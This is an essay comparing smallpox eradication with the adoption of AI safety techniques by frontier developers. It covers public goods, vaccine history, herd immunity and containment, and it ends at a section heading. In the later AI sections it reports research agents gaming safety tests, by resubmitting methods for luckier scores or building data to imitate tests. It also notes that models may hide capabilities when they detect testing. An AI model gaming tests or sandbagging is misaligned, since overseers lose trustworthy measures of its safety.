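# Smallpox eradication as a precedent for the universal adoption of AI safety techniques

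## The comparison between smallpox eradication and AI safety

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. The virus spread only among humans. It caused a fever and then a rash, left many survivors deeply scarred, and in its severe form killed about three in ten of the people who caught it. *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the toll of the twentieth century at up to 300 million deaths. The Future of Life Institute's announcement *Future Of Life Award 2020* (2020) gives a figure of 500 million for the disease's last century. In the mid-1960s smallpox still killed as many as two million people a year and infected another 15 million, according to the World Economic Forum's *At the height of the Cold War, the US and Soviet Union* (2016).

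In 1796 the English physician Edward Jenner developed a vaccine from cowpox, a related and much milder infection, and by 1801 he was predicting the "annihilation" of smallpox. *Control and Eradication*, by Miller, Barrett and Henderson, traces how long the prediction took to come true. The first director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed a global campaign in 1953, but several countries objected that eradication was not technically feasible. The Soviet Union proposed it again in 1958, and WHO's governing assembly adopted the proposal unanimously in 1959, but it had little funding. A far more serious effort, the Intensified Programme, began in January 1967. The last naturally transmitted case occurred in October 1977, less than eleven years into that programme and 181 years after Jenner developed the vaccine. Certification followed in 1979, and the assembly declared smallpox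 eradicated in May 1980.

AI safety poses a similar problem. A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains AI models near the current limit of capability, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the Chinese company DeepSeek. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) uses the word "frontier" only for highly capable models whose dangerous capabilities could pose a severe risk to public safety. A safety technique is a method of training, testing or securing such models that lowers the risk of serious harm, such as a test for dangerous capabilities before release or a monitor that catches harmful output. If one developer finds a technique that works very well, its competitors may still ignore it, and a model that lacks it could harm people far from the company that built it. The technique protects people only where developers adopt it, which means using it effectively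 and not just promising to use it.

### Discovery and adoption as public goods

A public good is something that people can enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of such a good equals the sum of everybody's efforts, which is called the summation rule. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules matter in practice. The supply of a best-shot good equals the largest single effort. For example, when a village searches for a lost child, only one searcher needs to find her. The supply of a weakest-link good equals the smallest effort. If each household maintains its own stretch of a dyke, water comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are.

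Smallpox eradication required both a best-shot good and a weakest-link good. The vaccine was a best-shot good, because a single success could serve the whole world. Ending transmission was a weakest-link good, because any country where the disease still circulated could reinfect the others. Botswana, for example, eliminated smallpox but was then reinfected from South Africa. According to Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication*, eradication succeeds only if vaccination in the least vaccinated country reaches the level at which transmission stops.

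Jenner had a smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the world took nearly two centuries to use it everywhere. Hirshleifer's comparison of the rules suggests that finding the vaccine should have been the harder part. He found that, relative to the summation rule, voluntary effort falls further short for best-shot goods and less far short for weakest-link goods. The intuition is that everybody can wait for somebody else to make a discovery, whereas a party that neglects its own stretch of dyke floods itself. Part of the explanation for the slow spread of vaccination is that eradication depends on local money, staff and transport as well as willingness. Barrett adds that the last countries may gain too little from completing eradication to do it without help.

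Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, sort AI safety work by the same rules. Their example of a best-shot good is a fundamental advance in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program behaves as its specification requires. Their example of a weakest-link good is basic safety capacity and monitoring in every jurisdiction that develops or deploys AI, which they compare to disease surveillance because an infection can arise in one place and cross any border. They place standards for assessing safety under the summation rule because these need contributions from many parties.

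*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI risk, includes a set of grades that shows how much depends on whether safety follows the summation rule or the weakest-link rule. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded seven developers on how openly they shared information about their products and risks. Anthropic scored highest with 3.7 points, an A-minus, and DeepSeek lowest with 0. Under the summation rule, the average of the seven scores, 2.0, would be a fair description of the industry, while under the weakest-link rule the industry's score would be 0. Openness is only a proxy for a safety technique, and the truth for AI may lie between the two rules, because how much harm one careless developer can do depends on how capable its models are.

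### Control, elimination and eradication

Public health officials have used the word "eradication" loosely, which matters for any comparison with it. Miller and colleagues define control as public action that holds a disease below the level individuals would reach by protecting themselves. Control comes in degrees and costs money every year. Elimination is the end of transmission in one country or region, where protection must continue because travellers can bring the disease back. Eradication is the end of transmission everywhere, and it requires certification, an independent finding that transmission has stopped. Eradication is all-or-nothing, and afterwards routine protection can end.

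These definitions are not fully settled. A 1997 conference at Dahlem in Germany tried to standardise them, but several eminent officials challenged the result at two later meetings. Some programmes have promised to eliminate a disease "as a public health threat", meaning that they would reduce cases to an acceptable number, not necessarily to zero.

The same confusion can arise in AI safety. If a few companies apply a technique to some of their models under government pressure, the result resembles control. If every developer in one country uses it fully, the result resembles elimination, with people there still exposed to models from abroad. Universal adoption would correspond to elimination in every country at once. It could probably never correspond to eradication in the full sense, because developers keep training new models and would have to apply the technique to each of them.

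### The argument from smallpox

Someone who takes smallpox as a reason for hope about AI safety is relying on an argument of roughly this form:

1. To end the danger of smallpox, every country in which the disease circulated had to adopt one discovery.
2. They did so because the vaccine, the disease and the institutions behind the campaign had certain features.
3. The adoption of AI safety techniques has the same features.
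4. Therefore a safety technique that one developer discovers can also spread to all frontier developers.

The opening premise is close to the historical record, though vaccine alone did not eradicate smallpox. Health workers also had to find and contain each outbreak. The claim about features is harder to establish, because CSIS counts seven attempts to eradicate a human disease and only one success, and a single success cannot show which of its features caused it. Luck may have contributed. Barrett quotes D. A. Henderson, the American epidemiologist who led the Intensified Programme, as saying that it succeeded "by only the narrowest of margins". Henderson and his colleagues also warned that smallpox was unique among candidates for eradication.

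The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is a claim about AI that the history of smallpox cannot prove. The conclusion is only that universal adoption can happen. Showing that it probably will happen would require knowing how often efforts with these features succeed, and the failed eradication programmes are as informative about that as the successful one.

### Three uses of the precedent, and who has made them

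The argument above uses the history of the smallpox vaccine to predict what will happen to AI safety techniques. This is the most demanding use of the comparison, because the prediction may fail if AI safety lacks even one relevant feature of the smallpox case.

Other people cite smallpox eradication as proof that rivals can cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign in the middle of the Cold War, and one case is enough to refute the view that hostile powers never work together against a common danger. But the example applies to AI only if cooperation requires comparable sacrifices from the rivals, and sharing vaccine revealed few secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that international cooperation is common in AI research, even between rivals, but that some observers view cooperation on AI with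 suspicion because of the risks it could bring.

Smallpox eradication can also serve as a contrast, in which one lists what the campaign had and identifies which of those things AI safety lacks. The contrast is useful even if the forecast fails, because the missing things are what somebody would have to build.

Writers most often cite smallpox eradication as proof that cooperation is possible, and most of them are writing about subjects other than AI. CSIS wrote its case study with the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, to inform relations between the United States and China, and named climate change and pandemics as the new common threats. The two institutions credit the success to WHO's role as a go-between, each superpower's self-interest, and health experts' ability to work without much political interference. *Ethical Dilemmas in Global Vaccine Cooperation and Countermeasures*,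 by scholars at the Chinese navy's medical university, draws a similar lesson for vaccine supply. The World Economic Forum article attributes the achievement to "diplomacy, flexibility, and cooperation", and notes that the vaccine was old. Medical Xpress (2018) opens with climate change and presents smallpox as "Exhibit A" that humanity can overcome its most daunting problems.

In 2020 the Future of Life Institute gave its annual award to William Foege and Viktor Zhdanov, whom Axios' *The doctors who saved millions of lives by helping eradicate smallpox* (2020) describes as the key figures behind the eradication. Although the institute works on AI, the lesson it drew in its announcement was about covid.

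Writers who compare smallpox eradication with AI safety appear to do so mostly in passing, for instance to encourage people who assume that somebody better placed will make the important decisions. That point is about persistence, and whether it is right doesn't depend on whether a safety technique resembles a vaccine.

Research on AI governance more often takes its precedents from nuclear weapons than from smallpox. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from China and other countries, issued a statement that said coordination had helped to avert thermonuclear war; *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) reproduces it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation, discusses adoption more directly. It reports that the US AI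 Safety Institute wanted good safety practices "globally adopted to the greatest extent possible", and it cites as a precedent the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union on permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Unlike smallpox, the nuclear cases resemble frontier AI development in that sharing safety technology can expose each side's sensitive information. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarises work by Ding, who found that because of this risk, sharing the more complex nuclear safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust. But the locks had to reach only the few states with nuclear weapons, so smallpox is the better test of whether a protective measure can spread to everyone who needs it, including those with little money or interest.

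For the contrasting use, the nearest model is Grey and Segerie's treatment of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They attribute its success to clear scientific consensus, available substitutes, and economic arrangements that made participation attractive to developing countries. AI, they add, moves faster, involves more diverse actors and has more immediate competitive consequences. Nobody in this literature works through smallpox at comparable length as a precedent for the spread of safety techniques, so the features that matter have to come from the history of the disease itself. They can be put as six questions, each of which applies to both cases:

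- Can others use the discovery? Jenner's vaccine protected people in any country. Blomquist and colleagues observe that some safety measures need advanced capabilities to work at all, and that others advance capabilities as a side effect, which gives a developer or a state reason to withhold them.
- How many must adopt it, and how fully? For smallpox the answer was every endemic country, that is, every country in which the disease circulated without anyone reintroducing it. Frontier developers are far fewer, but newcomers can join them.
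- Do those who adopt it gain by doing so? Vaccination protects the person who receives it as well as the neighbours. A safety technique may slow its user down while competitors enjoy part of the benefit.
- Who pays for adoption and coordinates it? Countries that have already protected themselves may have to finance the work in countries that have not, and somebody must persuade both.
- Can anyone see when adoption has failed? A smallpox patient had a visible rash. An AI company can present ordinary capability research as safety work, a practice that critics call safety-washing, and outsiders may be unable to tell the difference.
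- Does success last? The smallpox virus has not returned to circulation since 1977, and most of the world has stopped vaccinating against it. A safety technique that works on this year's models may fail on next year's.

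## What was discovered, and whether others could use it

People had to discover more or less only once that a mild infection can protect a person against a deadly one. But the smallpox vaccine that health workers carried in 1967 also depended on several later inventions, and inventors solved some problems more than once before a good solution spread.

In places where smallpox was endemic, people noticed long ago that survivors never caught the disease again, and that those who caught it through a scratch in the skin had a much milder case. *Early Efforts at Control*, a chapter of the history *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, traces variolation to these observations. Variolation meant deliberately giving a healthy person fluid or dried scabs from a smallpox patient's sores. It was about a tenth as deadly as smallpox caught naturally, but people who underwent it could infect others.

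Jenner's contribution was to use cowpox instead. He had heard the country belief that dairymaids who caught cowpox became immune to smallpox, and in 1796 he tested it. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Vaccination*, he took material from a sore on the arm of a dairymaid, Sarah Nelmes, and infected an eight-year-old boy, James Phipps, with it. He then exposed Phipps to smallpox, and the boy did not catch it. Jenner repeated the experiment on other children, including his own son. When he made his 1801 prediction, his method worked wherever a doctor had fresh material, but he had no good way to store or transport that material.

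### From a dairymaid's arm to a dry powder

The first obstacle was supply, because a doctor could not count on finding a cow with cowpox. Vaccinators got round this by taking fluid from the sore of a recently vaccinated person and scratching it into the arm of the next. They also sent the fluid long distances, dried on threads, ivory tips or glass slides. But arm-to-arm transfer needed an unbroken chain of freshly vaccinated people. Producers in Italy began to grow vaccine on the skin of cows early in the nineteenth century, and by the end of the century producers all over Europe were doing the same. Factory-type laboratories could then take over the supply of vaccine from local doctors.

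*Developments in Vaccination and Control Between 1900 and 1966*, another chapter of the same history, explains that at some point in that century the vaccine in most of the world stopped containing cowpox, the virus Jenner used, and came to contain a different virus, now called vaccinia. The reasons remain obscure, but nobody had set out to find a replacement. The virologist Allan Downie established the difference between the two viruses only in 1939. Vaccinia may be a hybrid, a descendant of cowpox altered by long cultivation, or the laboratory survivor of a virus now extinct in nature. The switch did no harm, because viruses of this family protect against one another, and the vaccine that eventually eradicated smallpox contained vaccinia.

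Heat was a harder problem. Producers mixed the vaccine with glycerol, which limited bacterial growth and let them ship liquid vaccine in thin glass tubes. Europe and North America eliminated smallpox with this vaccine. But above freezing, glycerol destroyed the virus rather quickly, and without refrigeration the vaccine lost its potency within days. In a 1920 report from Tanganyika, even the best vaccine worked in only 7 to 20 percent of first-time recipients. In Peru, vaccinators carried the vaccine by mule in kerosene refrigerators.

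Several laboratories found partial answers by drying the vaccine. In the 1920s, a researcher named Otten developed an air-dried vaccine in the Netherlands East Indies, now Indonesia. It helped the colony eliminate smallpox in 1937, but its quality varied from batch to batch and it was hard to produce on a large scale. The Vaccine Institute in Paris had a freeze-dried vaccine by the end of the First World War, and sent about ten million doses a year to France's African colonies between 1920 and 1940. Partly as a result, smallpox was less of a problem in the former French colonies when the Intensified Programme reached western Africa in 1967. Other tropical countries could have used the same vaccine decades earlier than they did.

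The version that did spread came from Leslie Collier, a graduate student at the Lister Institute in England. In 1948 its director asked him to make a vaccine that would stay stable at tropical temperatures. Collier used a recently invented type of centrifugal freeze-drier, a technology that had advanced because of the wartime demand for blood plasma. His main difficulty was phenol, which producers added to kill bacteria. As the mixture cooled, the phenol became so concentrated that it killed the virus too. Collier prevented this by adding peptone, a cheap soluble protein, and by 1953 the process was ready for full production.

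WHO arranged a comparison of Collier's vaccine with a freeze-dried vaccine from Michigan, which had proved the most heat-stable of four in an earlier test. Collier's vaccine gave 100 percent "takes", the skin reactions that show a vaccination has worked, after 64 weeks at either 37 or 45 °C. The Michigan vaccine's take rate at 37 °C fell to 72 percent after 16 weeks and to 10 percent after 32.

### The needle

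Vaccinators still had to get the vaccine into the skin. In the field they usually transferred a drop with a glass rod and then scratched or pressed it in with a lancet or needle, which was awkward and used a lot of vaccine. In the early 1960s Benjamin Rubin of the American company Wyeth Laboratories had the eye of a sewing needle ground down to leave two prongs, which held a droplet between them when the vaccinator dipped the needle. Wyeth patented this bifurcated needle in 1965. The principle was older than Rubin knew, as a book of 1817 had recommended a vaccination lancet with a slit like a pen's.

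WHO's staff then improved both the needle and the way people used it. They replaced scratching with 15 quick punctures at right angles to the skin, which even an illiterate vaccinator could easily learn. They also made the needle shorter and of harder steel, which made it cheaper and let vaccinators sterilise it in a flame and reuse it. In an Egyptian trial, one needle was used on 172 people in succession without losing effectiveness. *Smallpox Vaccine and Vaccination in the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme*, a chapter of the same history, reports that one dip lifted about 0.0025 millilitres of vaccine where older methods used 0.01, so the same supply vaccinated four times as many people. A thousand needles cost $5 in 1970, and the vaccine cost one or two cents a dose. Wyeth waived its royalties on needles made under contract with WHO.

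The needle also outlasted the jet injector, which forced vaccine through the skin under high pressure and was faster in expert hands. In a Brazilian trial in 1965, the injector allowed 44.5 vaccinations per hour of work, against 8 by the older method. However, it needed skilled maintenance. Health workers used it widely in Brazil, Zaire and western Africa but little elsewhere. By 1969 programmes that gave only smallpox vaccine had turned to the needle, so the technique that reached the most people was the one that required the least of its users.

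### Quality control

Even a cheap, well-designed vaccine was useless if it was weak. When the Intensified Programme began, WHO did not know how good most of the world's vaccine was. In 1967 it surveyed the producers, and 59 laboratories in 44 countries replied. Of these, 31 reported that their last three batches had all met WHO's standard for potency, and only 16 reported the same for heat stability. Most of these figures came from the producers' own tests.

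Independent tests gave worse results. Of 35 batches intended for the eradication programme, 22 failed, including some from industrialised countries. WHO concluded that no more than 10 percent of the vaccine in use in endemic countries met its requirements.

WHO had published requirements in 1959 and revised them in 1965, but the producers that failed lacked detailed instructions, good starting material and an outside check. WHO arranged for laboratories in Toronto and in Bilthoven, in the Netherlands, to test vaccine and advise producers. In March 1968 it brought together experts from five countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, to write a manual describing the simplest workable procedure for each stage of production.

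Commercial secrecy hindered the sharing of methods but did not prevent it. The Lister Institute led the field in freeze-drying. Because it financed part of its research by selling vaccine, it feared revealing trade secrets and refused to let the experts visit. But it allowed Colin Kaplan, the head of its vaccine department, to advise them, and the draft they worked from relied mainly on Lister methods.

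Bilthoven also produced a large stock of seed virus that other laboratories could use to grow vaccine, and a reference vaccine of known strength that they could use to check their measurements. Isao Arita of WHO and the Bilthoven laboratory showed that heating vaccine at 100 °C for an hour could reveal most of what had previously taken four weeks at 37 °C. Vaccine that failed the quick test still went through the slow one. The two reference laboratories found 36 percent of the batches they tested satisfactory in 1967 and 94 percent in 1973. Some governments closed their own production when they saw that their vaccine did not meet the standard.

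High-quality vaccine was not strictly necessary everywhere. Brazil eliminated smallpox even though three of its four laboratories often produced vaccine that failed the standard, especially for heat stability. It succeeded mainly because its staff stored and transported the vaccine carefully. Good vaccine was needed most where health services were too weak to compensate for bad vaccine.

### What a vaccinator did not need to know

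Jenner worked about a century before anyone knew what a virus was, and most people who used his discovery never needed to know how it worked. Four properties of the vaccine and the disease made this possible.

One dose was enough to protect someone who had never been vaccinated. In WHO's trials of the new needle in Egypt, Kenya and Liberia, between 98 and 100 percent of first vaccinations took. The smallpox virus was also stable, so the same vaccine kept working across countries and decades. Protection lasted for years but faded. In the same trials, 56 to 82 percent of people who were revaccinated had a major reaction, which suggests that the vaccine virus could still multiply in them.

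The fourth property was that a successful first vaccination left a visible mark, a blister within about a week and later a scar. The blister was a reliable sign of immunity. In a study of 625 children in Jamaica, researchers tested 105 of those with the characteristic blister and found protective antibodies in all but two. They found no such antibodies in the children without it. A supervisor could check a vaccinator's work by looking at people's arms.

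The sign was less reliable for repeat vaccinations. If nothing appeared on the skin, the person might already be immune or the vaccine might be dead. A WHO expert committee warned in 1964 that health workers often took the lack of a reaction as evidence of immunity, which gave them a false sense of security.

### How safety techniques have spread between AI developers

AI developers have copied one another's safety techniques. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method of learning from human feedback. People compare two pieces of a system's behaviour, a model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the system is then trained to produce behaviour that the model rates highly. OpenAI applied the method to its language models, and by 2023 Anthropic, Google and Meta were also using versions of it. It spread quickly partly because it made models more useful as well as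 less harmful.

In December 2022 Anthropic published a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. An AI system's judgments then replace much of the human feedback. Two years later DeepSeek reported using this approach to train its V3 model, but as a general source of feedback on open-ended questions and not specifically for safety. In December 2024 OpenAI described how it trained models to reason about the text of its safety rules before answering. Any developer can copy that procedure, but each has to write its own rules, so two companies using the same technique may forbid different things.

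The basic ideas have therefore spread between rivals at least as easily as Jenner's did. But the history of the vaccine suggests that publishing an idea does not ensure that others can use it, since laboratories had WHO's requirements for years and still produced weak vaccine. A research paper on a training method may leave out the data, settings and failed attempts that another developer would need to reproduce the result.

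In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide some recent evidence on the more direct question of whether a method that works on one developer's model works on another's. They built automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, that invent training methods to correct a specific failure in another model. They studied ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). They tried to correct small models from Alibaba, Microsoft, Meta, Google and the Allen Institute for AI.

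Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single processor and received scores on three to five safety tests. It kept trying for up to 48 hours. Each score was the share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result that the method had closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement. A separate evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and kept one safety test hidden from the agents.

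The leading method for each of the ten failures beat the original model on the hidden test. Methods chosen for further testing also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

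These results show that a method can still work when the size of the model changes. Because the comparison was between smaller and larger models, they do not show whether a method found on Google's model would work on Alibaba's. The procedure for finding methods did work on different developers' models. The agents improved small models from all five developers, and in separate week-long searches they improved much larger ones from Alibaba and another Chinese company, Zhipu. In an early study, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples, and it came close to the released model's scores on the ten failures.

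Chen and colleagues' work resembles the 1968 manual more than the vaccine, because it gives other developers a way to make what they need. They have published their code and tests. They also made each agent describe its method before seeing any results, and an AI monitor rejected descriptions that left out a detail a reader would need to repeat the work. Each agent's use of Claude cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. However, a developer that used the system as published would depend on a competitor's model to do its safety research.

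### Whether a safety technique resembles a vaccine

AI safety techniques may therefore be able to match the vaccine's low cost and ease of use, at least for failures that researchers can already measure. The vaccine's other properties are harder to match. A developer has to train each new model with the technique, so there is no equivalent of a single dose. There is also no one stable target, because models differ in their data and design, and people who want to misuse them look for new attacks when a defence succeeds.

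An AI model's protection can also be short-lived, because someone else may remove it, whereas nobody could undo a successful smallpox vaccination. The second Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, points out that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can strip out its safeguards relatively easily. Open-weight models are those whose internal parameters the developer has published, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that they are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed models. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove.

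The largest difference may be that AI safety techniques leave no visible mark, as smallpox vaccination did. The nearest equivalent is a score on a safety test, which is easier to misread than a scar. Chen and colleagues found that when agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not generalise. They also caught cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 agent runs, and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, and others built training data to imitate the test. A more capable model may also hide what it can do if it can tell that it is being tested. A good result is then ambiguous, like a repeat vaccination that leaves no mark, because the model may be safe or the test may have failed.

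### One discovery or continual research

One possible objection is that these differences defeat the comparison, because AI safety is a continuing research programme with no single discovery to share. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps human researchers work out how to align the next. On this view, a solution for one generation may not work for its successor. The paper also warns that automated research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, leading developers to believe wrongly that they had succeeded. Chen and colleagues avoid part of this danger by choosing failures for which good tests exist. They leave aside harder tasks, such as supervising systems whose work people cannot easily judge.

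The smallpox vaccine also needed continual research. In the roughly 170 years between Jenner's experiment and the bifurcated needle, other people changed the virus, the way it was grown, the form in which it was transported and the tool that put it into the skin. If the vaccine still counts as one discovery that spread everywhere, an AI safety technique that needs decades of improvement should not be ruled out for that reason.

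The reply is right about the history but leaves out the purpose of the improvements, which was to make the same protection cheaper, more reliable and easier to deliver. The smallpox virus did not evolve to defeat the vaccine, and Europe and North America got rid of the disease with a liquid preparation that was obsolete by 1967. Much AI safety research, by contrast, has to restore protection that would otherwise be lost as models change. Bengio and colleagues had to revise their research priorities after a single year, and now give urgent attention to tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. A delay in developing freeze-dried vaccine left tropical countries without a good product for longer, but the existing vaccine worked as well as before. During a delay in safety research, existing techniques may become less effective.

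The objection is therefore strong for new and poorly understood dangers, and much weaker for familiar ones. Bengio and colleagues judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They describe the science of keeping sexual abuse material out of AI systems as comparatively mature, and say progress there depends mainly on common standards, adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. For failures of this kind, AI developers are in roughly the same position as the vaccine producers in 1967, with adequate methods available but much of what is in use falling short of them.

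## How many had to adopt, and how fully

Smallpox was eradicated without vaccinating nearly everyone in every country, although WHO's own advisers once thought such coverage would be necessary. *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox* (Lane, 2006) recounts that they first recommended vaccinating 80 percent of the population, but that WHO's expert committee on smallpox raised the target to 100 percent in 1964. The committee thought smallpox was so contagious that it would reach any remaining pocket of unprotected people.

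Eradication required transmission to stop in every country, and some countries achieved this with much of their population unvaccinated. Mali, for example, eliminated smallpox with barely 51 percent of its people vaccinated. For AI, the corresponding question is whether every frontier developer must adopt a safety technique or a smaller number would be enough.

### The herd immunity threshold

The case for a vaccination target starts from the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. Suppose that a share p of the population is immune and that people mix at random. Each case then infects only R0 × (1 − p) others. The disease dies out if that number stays below one, which happens when

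p > 1 − 1/R0

The right-hand side is the herd immunity threshold. Above it, people who are not immune are also safer, because an infected person meets too few of them to keep the disease going.

No vaccine works for everyone who receives it. If a vaccine protects a share E of recipients, the share of the population that must receive it rises to (1 − 1/R0)/E. Fine, Eames and Heymann point out in *Herd Immunity* that if E is smaller than 1 − 1/R0, even vaccinating everyone would not eliminate the disease.

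For a disease with an R0 of 5, the herd immunity threshold is 1 − 1/5, so 80 percent of people must be immune. If the vaccine works in 95 percent of recipients, health workers must vaccinate 0.80/0.95 of the population, or about 84 percent. If it works in fewer than 80 percent, even vaccinating everyone is not enough. The weak vaccine used in Tanganyika in 1920 could not have produced herd immunity against such a disease.

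Researchers have had to estimate R0 for smallpox from old records. Nishiura, Brockmann and Eichner (2008) collected the published estimates in *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics*. The table gives the main estimates and the threshold each implies.

| Outbreaks studied | R0 | Share that must be immune |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and the United States, 18th to 20th centuries | 3.5 to 6.0 | 71 to 83% |
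| Paris, 17th century | 6.7 | 85% |
| Abakaliki, Nigeria, 1967, if nobody was immune at the start | 1.1 | 9% |
| Abakaliki, Nigeria, 1967, allowing for earlier immunity and uneven mixing | 6.9 | 86% |

The last two rows describe the same outbreak. The estimate of 1.1 is far too low because it treats people protected by earlier vaccination as if they had escaped infection by chance. Even the estimate of 6.9 has a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.5 to 10.1. *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, a review of outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War, warns against relying on any single figure, because smallpox spread at very different speeds in different circumstances.

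People do not mix at random, which can make outbreaks easier to prevent. Fine and colleagues imagine a population in which each case in a high-risk group infects five others in that group, while each case in a low-risk group infects only one other. R0 is 5, but vaccinating 80 percent of the high-risk group and no one else would prevent outbreaks.

High coverage can also be misleading if the people whom vaccinators miss live close together and mix mostly with each other. In Central Java in 1969, a survey found that more than 95 percent of 23 million people had been vaccinated. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, an article on what malaria programmes can learn from smallpox, reports that the province still had over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among unvaccinated people. Vaccinators elsewhere raised their totals by repeatedly vaccinating schoolchildren and others who were easy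 to reach. In Abakaliki, an independent check found 88 percent of the population effectively vaccinated, and an outbreak of 33 cases soon followed.

Barrett's condition for eradication is that even the least vaccinated country must reach the threshold. This condition comes from a model in which a country can fight the disease only by vaccinating. Real countries could also find infected people and stop them from infecting others.

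### Surveillance and containment

Foege, the American doctor who did most to develop this approach, compared it to fighting a fire. Firefighters pour water on the burning house and do not waste time on its neighbours in case the fire spreads. Lane describes six steps:

1. Teams searched for cases. In western Africa they took pictures of smallpox patients to markets and schools and asked whether anyone had seen a similar illness. Official reports in Nigeria captured only about 5 percent of cases.
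2. They isolated each patient, usually at home. Families had hidden patients from smallpox hospitals, where the care was poor.
3. They identified everyone who had been in close contact with the patient.
4. They vaccinated all of those contacts. The vaccine could still prevent the disease in someone who received it within about three days of exposure.
5. They watched the contacts, so that they could isolate anyone who developed a fever.
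6. They vaccinated the contacts' own contacts, which often meant the whole village, in case a vaccination had failed or they had missed someone.

Smallpox developed slowly enough to give the teams a chance to contain it. Nishiura and colleagues put the average time from infection to fever at 12.5 days. Only 2.7 percent of transmission happened before the fever, and 21.1 percent in the first three days of fever, before the rash. If a patient would otherwise infect six people, perfect isolation by the time the rash appears reduces that to about 1.4. This is still more than one, so isolation alone would not quite end an outbreak among people with no immunity.

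However, the more people are immune, the smaller the share of infections containment has to prevent. In the example with an R0 of 5, if half the population is immune, each case infects 2.5 others, and containment must prevent more than 60 percent of those infections to bring the number below one. It would have to prevent more than 80 percent if nobody were immune, and more than a third if 70 percent were. On Nishiura and colleagues' figures, isolating every patient before the rash would prevent about 76 percent of infections, which would be enough with half the population immune but not with nobody immune.

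### Eastern Nigeria, 1966–67

Foege's team first used containment because supplies were short. In December 1966 a missionary reported smallpox to them in a village in eastern Nigeria. They borrowed transport and vaccinated people in the village and along nearby roads, and the outbreak of 19 cases stopped within four weeks. *Western and Central Africa*, a chapter of the history *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, reports that missionaries with a radio network helped them find two more outbreaks, of 14 and 5 cases. The team ended both within three weeks by vaccinating household and village contacts.

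They then set up weekly radio reports from clinics and concentrated on the northern edge of the region, where most cases were. In Abakaliki they vaccinated 46,500 people in a week. By May 1967 they had recorded 754 cases, including 180 deaths. In June they vaccinated people in and around Enugu, the last place the disease was circulating, and by the end of the month transmission appeared to have stopped. In six months they had vaccinated 750,000 of the region's 12 million people, or about 6 percent.

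That figure makes containment look more effective than it was. Earlier campaigns had given some people immunity, although the level was not high. Outbreaks usually began near the northern border and spread south, so smallpox probably did not circulate continuously in most of the region. The area of the first outbreaks had not recorded an epidemic since 1950. The team also reached many of the 750,000 through mass vaccination in the affected districts. Health workers in Nigeria stopped transmission without vaccinating most of the population, but this does not show that 6 percent immunity was enough.

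The experience still changed the programme. In June 1968 Foege proposed that the western African countries where smallpox remained give priority to finding and containing outbreaks. They would begin in September or October, when cases were fewest, to prevent the larger epidemics that came later in the season. Every country agreed except Nigeria, which chose to finish its mass vaccination campaign first because of the civil war. At that point vaccinators had reached about 35 percent of the region's people. By the middle of 1970 the region was free of smallpox.

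### India, 1973–75

In India smallpox persisted despite high vaccination coverage. An essay in The India Forum (2020) notes that the country reported about 80,000 cases in 1967, almost the same as in 1963, when its national programme started. *Herd immunity*, an article about covid, reports that by 1973 India had reached the goal of vaccinating 80 percent of its people, yet it had 88,114 cases that year.

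India's crowded population helped smallpox spread. The country also had about 25 million births a year, which made 80 percent vaccination coverage an impractical target, according to the University of Michigan Library's *India Engages the Pandemic*. Over a five-year campaign, that meant about 125 million more children without immunity.

But the disease was less widespread than the totals suggest. A study of one heavily infected Indian district found that no more than 1 percent of its villages had smallpox at any one time. A vaccinator sent to a random village would almost always have found no smallpox there, so the programme could gain a great deal by finding out where the cases were.

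In September 1973 India and the four other countries where smallpox remained endemic began much more intensive campaigns. Health workers in India searched for cases house by house and contained each outbreak, sometimes by vaccinating people against their will. Reported cases rose at first, to about 188,000 in 1974, partly because searchers found previously unreported outbreaks. India's last case occurred in May 1975, 20 months after the intensified campaign began.

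### How much earlier vaccination contributed

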